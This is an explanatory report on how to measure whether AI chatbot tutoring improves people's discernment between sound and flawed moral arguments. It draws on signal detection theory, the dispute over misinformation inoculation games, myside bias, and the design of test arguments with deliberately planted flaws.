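# Telling sound moral arguments from sophistical ones after AI tutoring

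## Discernment, deference and why agreement is the wrong test

Many people now take moral questions to AI chatbots, such as whether eating meat is wrong or what they owe an ageing parent. The chatbot explains, sometimes asks questions back, and can set practice problems, all of which we call AI tutoring here. This tutoring might make people better at telling good moral arguments from persuasive bad ones on their own, or it might just make them agree with the chatbot.

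Suppose a chatbot explains the ethics of organ donation well to Ana. A week later, without the chatbot, she reads twenty new arguments and marks each one as acceptable or not. If all twenty are good and her score is the number she accepts, she could get full marks either because she had learned a great deal or because she marked every argument acceptable without reading it.

The remedy is to make half of the arguments bad. The invented figures below show what Ana's answers could then look like.

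| Learner | Good arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Ana before tutoring | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| Ana, warier but no sharper | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Ana, sharper | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 |

The last column is a rough measure of discernment, the ability to separate sound arguments from flawed ones. Warier Ana accepts half as many flawed arguments as before, but she now also rejects half of the good ones. She has only raised her acceptance threshold, so any argument, good or bad, must seem more convincing before she agrees to it. This blanket scepticism would earn her a better score on a test made up entirely of bad arguments, just as credulity would on a test of only good ones. Signal detection theory offers finer ways to separate threshold from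 discernment, which this report discusses with the manipulation games.

### What counts as a sound argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion, and as sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but not sound. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding the flaw doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Ana's test must therefore treat whether the argument is good as a separate question from whether she believes its conclusion, and it need not include the second question. Otherwise the test will pick up myside bias, people's tendency to accept too easily arguments for what they already think.

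In ethics, the strict definition is hard to apply because the premises are themselves disputed. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Evaluating Arguments*, a teaching page, presents two arguments about an infant, Baby Theresa, whose organs could help other children. One starts from the premise that we ought to benefit people whenever we can do so without harming anyone else. A transplant would benefit the other children and would not harm Theresa, so we ought to transplant. The opposing argument starts from the premise that it is wrong to use people merely as means. Both arguments can be put in a valid form, but they reach opposite conclusions, so at most one can be sound in the logician's sense. To mark Ana's answers by that standard, the test's designers would first have to settle one of the oldest disputes in moral philosophy, and her score would still partly measure agreement, in this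 case with the designers.

A weaker definition avoids this problem by counting an argument as sound if it has no identifiable flaw in its inference, relevance or factual premises, while leaving open whether its basic moral premises are true. Both transplant arguments could pass. This definition also allows analogies and arguments from probable consequences, which are not deductively valid but which most everyday moral arguments rely on. Its drawback is that careful reasoning from a repugnant premise passes too. The distinction between factual and moral premises is also not always clear. Whether a transplant would "harm" Theresa depends on both medical facts and what one takes harm to be, and test items that depend on such a premise are poor ones.

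A sophistical argument persuades despite an identifiable flaw. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes logical fallacies similarly, as "flawed but persuasive and misleading reasoning patterns". In one of its examples, someone concludes that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend has been involved in scandals. The paper's analysis follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who split arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, the often unspoken assumption that connects the two. Here the claim is that the candidate is unfit, and the grounds are the friend's scandals. The flaw is in the unspoken warrant that a friend's misconduct shows the candidate's own incompetence. The definition requires persuasiveness as well as a flaw because an argument that fools nobody cannot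 be used to test whether tutoring has helped.

### Conclusions, trust and the ability to judge reasons

A tutor can change a person's conclusion, their trust in the tutor, or their ability to assess reasons. Any one of these can change without the others.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. The researchers had programmed one with deontological principles, on which certain rules bind us whatever the outcome, and the other with utilitarian principles, on which the right act produces the most well-being overall. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, with no chatbot present, the groups still differed by about half a standard deviation in deontological leaning and nearly three quarters of one in utilitarian leaning. Lyu and colleagues take this persistence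 as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the two groups had moved in different directions, and nobody asked either of them to tell a good argument for its new outlook from a bad one. The dilemmas were also the same each time. The experiment shows that people's conclusions changed lastingly, but their judgement may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Trust is no better than agreement as a measure of discernment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of 53 people in which a chatbot pushed initially strict ratings of wrongdoing towards leniency and initially lenient ones towards strictness. The ratings moved as intended, and the shift was still present two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. Regression to the mean could also move ratings towards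 the middle, but the researchers report ruling it out in further analyses. Participants rated this chatbot as no more convincing than a neutral one that had avoided moral topics, so asking people how persuasive they found a tutor reveals little about how it affected them.

### Deferring and understanding

People can accept the same advice in different ways. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of a friend who tells you not to buy a certain bicycle. You might drop the idea because your friend said so. Or your friend might remind you that you only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work, and you then see for yourself that a downhill mountain bike is a bad choice. The first is deference, because your reason for holding the view is that your friend holds it. In the second case you weigh the reasons yourself, which you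 could do even if you distrusted your friend. People often do some of each. A later case covers the paper's experiments on which of the two happens with chatbot advice.

Philosophers have argued for some time about whether deference is a bad thing in moral matters. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, reviews the debate and defends a position in it. Her central case is pure moral testimony, a bare verdict such as "it is wrong to eat animals" with no reasons attached. Taking a friend's word that animals can suffer seems fine. Taking her word that eating them is wrong seems odd, even if she is reliable and you would gain knowledge by it. On Hills's account, what you would miss is moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true, and she analyses that grasp as a set of abilities. Let p be a moral claim, q the reason why it is true, and p′ and q′ a similar but different claim and reason.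 Someone who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer p, or probably p, from q;
4. infer p′, or probably p′, from q′;
5. given p, supply q as the explanation;
6. given p′, supply q′.

Ana could do most of this by remembering what the chatbot told her, but the fourth and sixth abilities concern cases nobody has explained to her. This is a philosophical reason, in addition to the statistical ones, to test people on new arguments. Hills also holds that understanding, like know-how, takes practice to acquire and is not usually passed on by testimony. Her list does not mention rejecting a bad explanation, but reliably inferring p′ from q′ seems to require sometimes noticing that a supposed reason does not support p′.

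Discernment in the working sense is still less than moral understanding. A person can understand why a moral claim is true only if it is true, but someone with badly mistaken moral views might be excellent at spotting faulty inferences.

There is a serious case for deferring. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but bad at recognising the less blatant instances. When women tell him that certain men are sexist and he cannot see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Paulina Sliwa goes further and argues that nothing is wrong with moral testimony as such. She says the examples that make it look odd involve people ignorant of moral basics, questions so disputed that no reliable adviser exists, or people trying to dodge responsibility. Hills partly agrees. She accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can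 tell them what to do, and she thinks trusting testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies to her that even if testimony yields mere knowledge, it does not follow that we would understand more by ignoring it.

An AI tutor usually gives reasons, so it seldom offers pure testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of understanding. That is true, but a learner may also accept the verdict without considering the reasons.

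A low score on an unaided test shows that a person depends on having chosen a good adviser and on that adviser being right. It does not show that the person was wrong to take advice, since Peter might score badly and still treat people better for having taken it.

### Doing well with help and doing well without it

Research on AI help in other subjects shows why Ana has to take her test with the chatbot closed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Their practice results were 48% better with it, but in the exam, without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it.

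Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller reversal after about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, with 585 people analysed, those who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 71% of the final three problems without help, against 77% for the control group. Those who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants had chosen how to use it.

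AI assistance does not always do this damage. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles and offered help at a price. For those who took help, performance during the assisted phase overestimated how well they could later do alone. But final accuracy was about the same in all the randomised groups, and the group with the cheapest help was only slower. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain lasted a week. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a supervised AI tutor beat human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on transfer to a new topic, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero.

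None of these results supports inferring unaided skill from assisted performance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) even reports a negative correlation (−0.31) between the two in a game played for 64 discs. The tasks in these studies have right answers and are mostly in mathematics and puzzles, so we can only guess how far the results predict anything about moral argument.

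### The basic design

Trattner's working paper *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a protocol for AI fact-checking tools that would carry over to moral arguments with modest changes. Nobody has yet validated the protocol as a whole. Participants first judge a set of items alone. Researchers then randomly assign them to practise with the AI system, practise the same task without AI, or spend the same time on something unrelated. After an interval, for instance 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new items, again without AI.

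For moral arguments, the outcome would be discernment, D = S − F, where S is the share of sound arguments a person accepts on the unaided test and F is the share of flawed ones they accept. The effect of tutoring is the average D in the tutored group minus the average D in a comparison group. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the proportion of correct answers is (1 + D)/2, so someone who accepts every argument gets half marks. S and F also need to be reported separately, because D alone would not distinguish warier Ana from untutored Ana.

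What a study concludes about AI tutoring depends on its comparison group. Trattner gives a hypothetical case in which accuracy after the delay is 70% following AI practice, 70% following practice without AI and 60% following the unrelated activity. In this case, people learned something from the AI tutor, but no more than they would have learned by practising on their own. A study would need both comparison groups to show this.

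Ana would take one test straight after the tutoring and another after the delay, because a gain that vanishes within a week is of little use to her. Since the first test also gives practice, Trattner suggests giving intermediate tests to a randomly chosen part of each group, so that the rest take the delayed test without that practice. Each test needs new items, and researchers should rotate them between tests so that an easier set is not mistaken for learning. The tutor should also be unable to teach to the test. In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second. Trattner also points out that testing people with an assistant that is always correct cannot show whether they would catch a fallible one's mistakes. That matters for Ana because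 her chatbot will at some point give her a bad argument.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers since 2025, found related studies but none of exactly this kind for moral arguments, though one could have been published elsewhere. Shi and colleagues built LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people about fallacies by questioning and rebutting them. Twenty people debated with it and rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5), but the main results include no test of whether anyone got better at spotting fallacies. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports large before-and-after gains in ethical sensitivity among people who discussed technology design with AI agents, but noticing that a design raises an ethical issue is a different skill from judging an argument about it. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people in discussion groups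 with a supportive AI teammate scored higher on moral reasoning than people in groups without one. However, the score reflected how far speakers backed their claims with reasons or qualifications, so a skilled sophist would also do very well on it.

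## Games that teach people to spot manipulation: discernment or general suspicion?

Bad News is a free browser game, about 15 minutes long, in which the player becomes a fake-news publisher. The player wins by gathering followers without losing all credibility, using six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Over a million people have played it. Go Viral!, a five-minute game, deals only with COVID-19 and teaches fearmongering, the use of fake experts and conspiracy theories.

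Both games draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that exposing people to a weakened persuasive attack helps them resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. The games teach manipulation techniques rather than the facts of particular stories, so the lesson should help with stories the player has never seen. Moral tutoring would need the same kind of transfer. Psychologists disagree about whether players learn to spot manipulation in new stories or simply become more suspicious of everything.

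### The first results

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first large study of the game Bad News in 2019. More than 14,000 players rated the same five headlines, three false and two true, before and after playing, on a scale from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). Ratings of the false headlines fell by 0.3 standard deviations or more, while ratings of the true ones hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the game helps people spot misinformation.

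Two follow-up papers used random assignment, with Tetris as the comparison. In the first, 198 people rated 18 false posts and three true ones. Bad News players lowered their ratings of the false posts more than Tetris players did, but the published analysis left out the true posts. The second paper also left true items out of its main analysis. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, objected that such results cannot show whether players became better at telling true from false or only more suspicious. They also argued that suspicion can do more harm than credulity, since someone who rejects good evidence about vaccines may be worse off than someone who believes a silly story about phone masts.

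### Separating the threshold from discernment

They used signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. Two operators could be equally good at reading the screen and still make different errors. One who reported every blip would miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms, while one who reported almost nothing would raise few false alarms but miss many aircraft.

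Suppose Ana now reads 100 new arguments, 50 sound and 50 flawed. The theory assumes that each argument gives her some impression of soundness, which we can picture as a point on a line. The points for each kind of argument form a bell curve. Sound arguments tend to land further up the line than flawed ones, but not always, so the two curves overlap. Ana accepts any argument that lands above her threshold. Her discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. It stays the same wherever she puts the threshold.

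Nobody can see these curves, but we can work out the distance from her answers. Let H be the share of sound arguments she accepts, which the basic design called S, and F the share of flawed ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52, z(0.3) is about −0.52 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

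d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where c measures the threshold. A positive c means that Ana is strict, and a negative c that she is lenient.

To see why this works, we can measure positions from the centre of the flawed curve and put the threshold at t. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes t and leaves d′. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives t − d′/2, the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves.

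The invented figures below show Ana before tutoring and three ways she might turn out afterwards.

| Ana | Sound accepted, of 50 | Flawed accepted, of 50 | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 35 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| After: blanket scepticism | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| After: deference | 45 | 39 | 0.12 | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| After: discernment | 35 | 15 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

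Sceptical Ana and discerning Ana both reject 35 of the 50 flawed arguments, so they differ only in how they judge the sound ones. In the deference row, H − F falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because Ana has become much more lenient. Her d′ has barely changed, so the fall doesn't indicate a loss of judgement. She might be deferring to the tutor, or she might have grown tired of finding fault. A researcher would need evidence beyond these figures to call it deference.

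If Ana accepts all 50 sound arguments, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction is to add a half to the number she accepted and one to the number she read. Chance is a bigger problem, because even with 100 arguments the standard error of her d′ is about 0.26 both before tutoring and in the last row. Her rise from 0.52 to 1.05 could still be luck, so a study has to average over many people.

### Why average ratings mislead

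Participants in the game studies gave ratings from 1 to 7, and most of the studies compared average ratings. A drop in headline ratings after a game could come from a change in how people use the scale, even if they think no less of the headlines. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate this problem in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* with an example from Higham's career. He moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. After seeing his colleagues' marks, he lowered his own to average about 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not dropped.

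Subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones does not cancel this out. Higham and colleagues calculated this difference for three imaginary cases with the same discernment, a d′ of exactly 1. It is 0.997 when people use the whole scale, 1.184 when they are stricter, and 2.180 when they give mostly 1s and 7s. A game that only made people use the ends of the scale more would therefore seem to double their discernment.

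Their alternative is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. It treats each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold:

1. Find the share of true items rated 7 and the share of false items rated 7. In the first imaginary case these are 2.3% and 0.1%.
2. Do the same for items rated 6 or higher, then 5 or higher, and so on. At 5 or higher the shares are 50% and 16%, and at 4 or higher they are 84% and 50%.
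3. Plot each pair as a point, with the false items on the horizontal axis and the true items on the vertical, and join the points.

Guessing gives a straight diagonal line. Better discernment bends the curve towards the top left corner, whereas a stricter threshold only moves the points along the same curve towards the bottom left. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. On the bell-curve model, Ana's AUC would be about 0.64 before tutoring and 0.77 if she had become discerning. In the three imaginary cases, AUC varied by only 0.019.

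The bend in the curve is also why a larger fall for false items than for true ones is weak evidence of better discernment. Suppose someone accepts 90% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones, then becomes stricter but no better at telling them apart. They might now accept 80% and 33%. Acceptance has fallen more for the flawed arguments, and H − F has risen from 40 points to 47, but d′ is 1.28 both times. The simple difference D in the basic design can rise in the same way, so a study of moral tutoring should report d′ or AUC beside it.

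### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the raw ratings from five published papers, with 17,867 participants. For each person they calculated the AUC and a bias index from −1 (calls everything true) to +1 (calls everything false). These are the averages for the groups that played one of the two games. Where a group took several later tests, "after" is the average of those tests.

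| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 online players | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 people | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 480 online players, headline set A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, 480 online players, headline set B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad News, 58 people followed for 13 weeks | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
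| Bad News, 54 people followed for 9 weeks | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, 1,771 online players | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 151 people followed for a week | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Bias moved towards "false" in every group, significantly in all but one. AUC rose significantly in three groups, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham doubt each result. In the largest group, the two true headlines were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, which was unlikely to change their belief in such widely reported news. The false headlines were obscure inventions, such as a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. In the large Go Viral! group, the gain was only 0.06 standard deviations. In the smaller one, it appeared only after a week, on a new and apparently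 easier set of items, and Tetris players also improved on that set.

Across the pooled studies, AUC, which measures discernment, rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played the games and by 0.09 in the control groups. The difference of 0.08 was not significant (p = 0.61). Bias rose by 0.57 and 0.16 respectively, a significant difference. This is good evidence that the games made players stricter, but weaker evidence that they did not improve discernment. The figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in AUC, so a modest benefit remains possible.

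Players might rate everything lower for two different reasons. They may see the headlines just as before but demand more before giving a high rating. The tests could encourage this, because most contained far more false items than true ones and players may have noticed, though the Go Viral! test had equal numbers and its players became stricter too. Or players may now see manipulation everywhere, including in true stories. They would sometimes be right, since reputable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language. Both explanations predict the same H and F, so signal detection theory can't tell them apart. A teacher would need to know which explanation is correct, because an overcautious pupil needs reassurance, while a pupil who has learned to react to the wrong features needs different lessons.

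A separate research group got a similar result with new data. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) found that the game made people's responses more conservative and had little if any effect on their ability to tell true posts from false. Their participants were 353 Canadian undergraduates, including a control group.

### The case for the games

In October 2025, advocates of inoculation replied with a much larger reanalysis that also used signal detection theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It reports that both games and short videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall. Van der Linden, who had helped run the first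 large Bad News study, was on the team.

The two reanalyses used the same theory but reached different conclusions. The difference in coverage may be part of the reason, since the 2023 paper covered only the two games and Simchon and colleagues added videos. It can't be the whole explanation, because Simchon and colleagues found an improvement for the games as well.

The statistical models differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate AUC for each person, often from only two or three true items, and such scores are noisy. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for people, experiments and the whole collection together. With this model and far more data, they could detect improvements that the earlier analysis would miss. Part of the disagreement over discernment may therefore be about how large the benefit is, since a small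 one would fit both sets of results.

The disagreement over bias is harder to explain this way. An increase as large as the 2023 paper's should show up clearly in 37,025 people if it were general. The disagreement more probably comes from the choice of experiments and test items, or from how each model estimates bias. Running both models on the same experiments would help settle it.

The psychologist Tom Stafford also worries about the items. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter essay on the dispute, he notes that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' extended group. If their false headlines shared a clear but unrealistic sign of being false, people could learn to spot that sign, and 33 experiments would be little better as evidence than one. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works,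 though he still sees room for doubt.

Two months after Simchon and colleagues, three critics published a new experiment in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). It followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had found a sizeable gain in discernment, 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study had seen one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set might simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the sets for half of them. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and bias did not change significantly either. They had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They don't discuss the 33-experiment analysis, so their paper adds evidence but doesn't reply to it directly.

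Seabrooke and colleagues list other recent results in which the game Bad News improved discernment. The gain was 0.06 standard deviations among 516 Swedish school students, and 0.19 among 882 online players in an experiment on adding feedback exercises to such games. They doubt that effects so small matter much in practice. They suggest that the game falls short because it gives players little practice in recognising true news, and because some of the techniques it teaches also occur in honest reporting.

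On the evidence so far, if playing these games sharpens judgement at all, it probably does so only a little.

### Telling people that persuasion is not proof

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, classified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a short briefing on them. The full version included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions, including the full briefing, the briefing without the reminder, and no briefing. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones.

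The main measure was the difference between average ratings of true and false claims, which Higham and colleagues warn against using. This difference was 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with none, but the effect was not significant. On a secondary measure, AUC, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant (p = 0.047). The benefit was clearer for unfamiliar claims, at 0.42 points, and close to zero for familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so learning about persuasion does not have to make people cynical.

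People did not become cynical with or without the reminder, but one language model did when the reminder was left out. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate claims while playing the role of various American adults. The briefing without the reminder lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its rating of false ones. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had without any briefing. This is weak evidence about human learners, but it is a clear example of how a lesson about suspicious features can go wrong.

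### Myside bias as a third measure

Ana might use one threshold for conclusions she likes and another for those she dislikes. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues therefore measure myside bias separately from discernment and from the overall threshold. They subtract c for the items that agree with a person's views from c for the items that go against them. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes such a measure using statements for and against COVID-19 vaccines. In the study it cites, by Nahon and colleagues, this bias predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than discernment did.

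Suppose that half of Ana's 100 arguments, 25 sound and 25 flawed, have conclusions she already favours. Before tutoring, she accepts 22 of the sound arguments and 18 of the flawed ones in this half. In the other half, where she dislikes the conclusions, she accepts 13 sound arguments and 7 flawed ones. The totals are still 35 and 25, as in the first row of her table. Her c is −0.88 for the conclusions she likes and 0.27 for the others, so her myside bias is 1.15. Her d′ is about 0.6 in each half, so she tells sound arguments from flawed ones about equally well in both, but she applies a much higher standard when she dislikes the conclusion.

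Her d′ over all 100 arguments was only 0.52, lower than in either half, because it pooled judgments made with two different thresholds. If a tutor persuaded her to use the same threshold for both sides and taught her nothing else, the overall d′ would rise to about 0.6. Researchers who did not split the items would mistake this gain in fairness, though good in itself, for a small gain in discernment.

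Research on news finds much the same pattern as in Ana's case. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), found that people were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics (by 0.78 standard deviations), but found no evidence that they told true news from false any better or worse when it suited their politics. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, an article on Gawronski's work, adds that partisan bias more often leads people to doubt truths than to believe falsehoods. If moral arguments are similar, a test of only flawed arguments would miss most of the harm that myside bias does.

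A study more directly about arguments supports the same conclusion. People tend to call an invalid argument valid when its content is believable, and psychologists had long treated this as a failure of reasoning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report that Heit and Rotello used ROC curves in 2014 to show that the tendency reflected response bias: people accepted believable arguments more readily, whether valid or not.

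AI tutoring adds a difficulty because the tutor may change the views that define the two sides. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots, for instance, shifted people's moral outlooks for at least two weeks. Ana may like an argument after tutoring that she disliked before. Researchers should record her opinion of each conclusion at both times, or they may mistake a change of mind for a change in bias.

### From headlines to moral arguments

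Ana has to judge whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, whereas people judging a headline decide whether its claim is true. The instructions must make this difference clear to her. The test also needs sound and flawed arguments on both sides of each issue. Otherwise she could score well by accepting the arguments for her own side and rejecting the rest.

The answer key is also less reliable. Fact-checkers can usually establish whether a headline is true, but the designers of a moral test decide which arguments count as flawed, and they will sometimes be wrong. If they mislabel a tenth of the items of each kind, someone with perfect judgement would accept only 90% of the arguments labelled sound and 10% of those labelled flawed. Her d′ would be about 2.6 when it should be infinite. Designers can reduce such errors by planting a known flaw in an otherwise acceptable argument.

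The techniques that Bad News teaches would be poor guides to moral arguments. A case against factory farming may describe a sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn round. The description is emotional, but it is also a relevant premise, because the animal's suffering is the reason for the conclusion. A learner who has been taught to distrust emotional language may reject the argument because of the description that supports it. Lessons on named fallacies could cause a similar problem, since some appeals to authority or to consequences are reasonable. A fair test would use vivid language equally often in sound and flawed arguments.

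It is also harder to say how strict Ana should be. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that general suspicion of news does harm on balance, because most of the news people meet is true. Nobody has a comparable figure for moral arguments, and the share that are sound must depend on whom one listens to. If nine in ten of the arguments Ana met were sound, the deferring Ana of the table would judge 83% of them correctly, the discerning Ana 70% and the sceptical Ana 52%. If nine in ten were flawed, the figures would be 29%, 70% and 68%. Deference therefore works well among honest and careful advisers but very badly among sophists. Discerning Ana could do better than 70% in either case by adjusting her threshold, if she knew whether most of the arguments she met were sound.

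## Building moral arguments with a known flaw

People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that a particular argument against it is bad. Ana's test depends on this, because its designers must know which arguments are flawed without knowing the right answer to the moral question. Psychologists have already built tests of whether people recognise fallacies, and the designers can copy much from these tests but should avoid a few of their features.

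### Existing tests of fallacy recognition

Psychologists in Finland wrote 63 fallacies and 57 reasonable arguments in everyday language and asked 58 volunteers to mark each one as strong or weak. They based the fallacies on textbook types, such as the straw man and the slippery slope, and gave the reasonable arguments similar length and grammar. Some items form close pairs. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that most heroin users have tried cannabis. The conclusion of the fallacy is that most cannabis users end up on heroin, while that of the reasonable argument is only that some do. A few items concern ethics, including an argument for keeping the death penalty because monstrous deeds would otherwise go unpunished, which overlooks prison as a punishment.

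The researchers scored the answers for discernment (d′) and threshold (c). Halfway through, they told 30 of the volunteers to go by first impressions and the other 28 to think carefully. Neither measure differed significantly between the two instructions. That may be because people made very few errors from the start, so careful thinking had little room to help. The researchers did not record whether people agreed with the conclusions. Someone who marked the death penalty item as weak may have noticed the missing alternative, or may just have opposed the death penalty.

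A larger Finnish survey dealt with this second problem. Its 1,325 participants gave their views on cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, then rated 50 fallacies on these topics from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). For each topic, five types of fallacy appeared once on each side. Fallacies that supported a person's own view averaged 2.63, and those against it 1.98. Personal attacks were the easiest to see through, averaging 1.71, and slippery slopes the hardest, at 2.67. Averaged over the ten sets of fallacies, people's attitudes accounted for 21% of the variation in ratings, and thinking style and scientific literacy together for about 7%.

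People who did well on measures of scientific reasoning and open-minded thinking gave the fallacies lower ratings, especially the fallacies on their own side. The researchers concluded that such people are better at detecting fallacies. They may be right, but the analysis left out the Finnish survey's 20 strong arguments, which were included only as filler. Someone who gave every argument a 1 would therefore have appeared to be the best at detecting fallacies. The early studies of the game Bad News had the same weakness.

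### Showing a flaw without settling the question

A flaw is suitable for a moral test if designers can show it is there without assuming that the conclusion is true or false. Six kinds of flaw meet this condition, some more easily than others. The examples are invented.

| Flaw | Example | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | All cruelty is wrong. Breaking that promise was wrong. So breaking it was cruel. | Find an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion: all dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all cats are dogs. |
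| Equivocation | It is wrong to discriminate. Hiring the best-qualified applicant means discriminating between applicants. So it is wrong to hire the best-qualified applicant. | Keep to one meaning throughout. If "discriminate" means "treat unfairly", the second premise is false. If it means "tell apart", the first is. |
| Circularity | Euthanasia is wrong, because nobody should ever end a patient's life, even at the patient's request. | Ask whether someone undecided about euthanasia could accept the premise before making up their mind. |
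| Irrelevant premise | The senator who wants to ban fox hunting was once fined for speeding. So fox hunting should stay legal. | Suppose the senator had never been fined. The case for hunting is no weaker. |
| False factual premise | Fish have no nerves, so they feel no pain. It is fine to hook animals that feel no pain. So it is fine to hook fish. | Look it up in a biology textbook. |
| Proving too much | It is wrong to do anything to people without their consent. Babies cannot consent to vaccination. So it is wrong to vaccinate babies. | Apply the reasoning to something the arguer accepts. Babies cannot consent to being washed either. |

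Someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong can see that the circular argument gives an undecided person no reason to agree. An opponent of vaccination can admit that the consent argument would also rule out washing babies, and look for a better argument.

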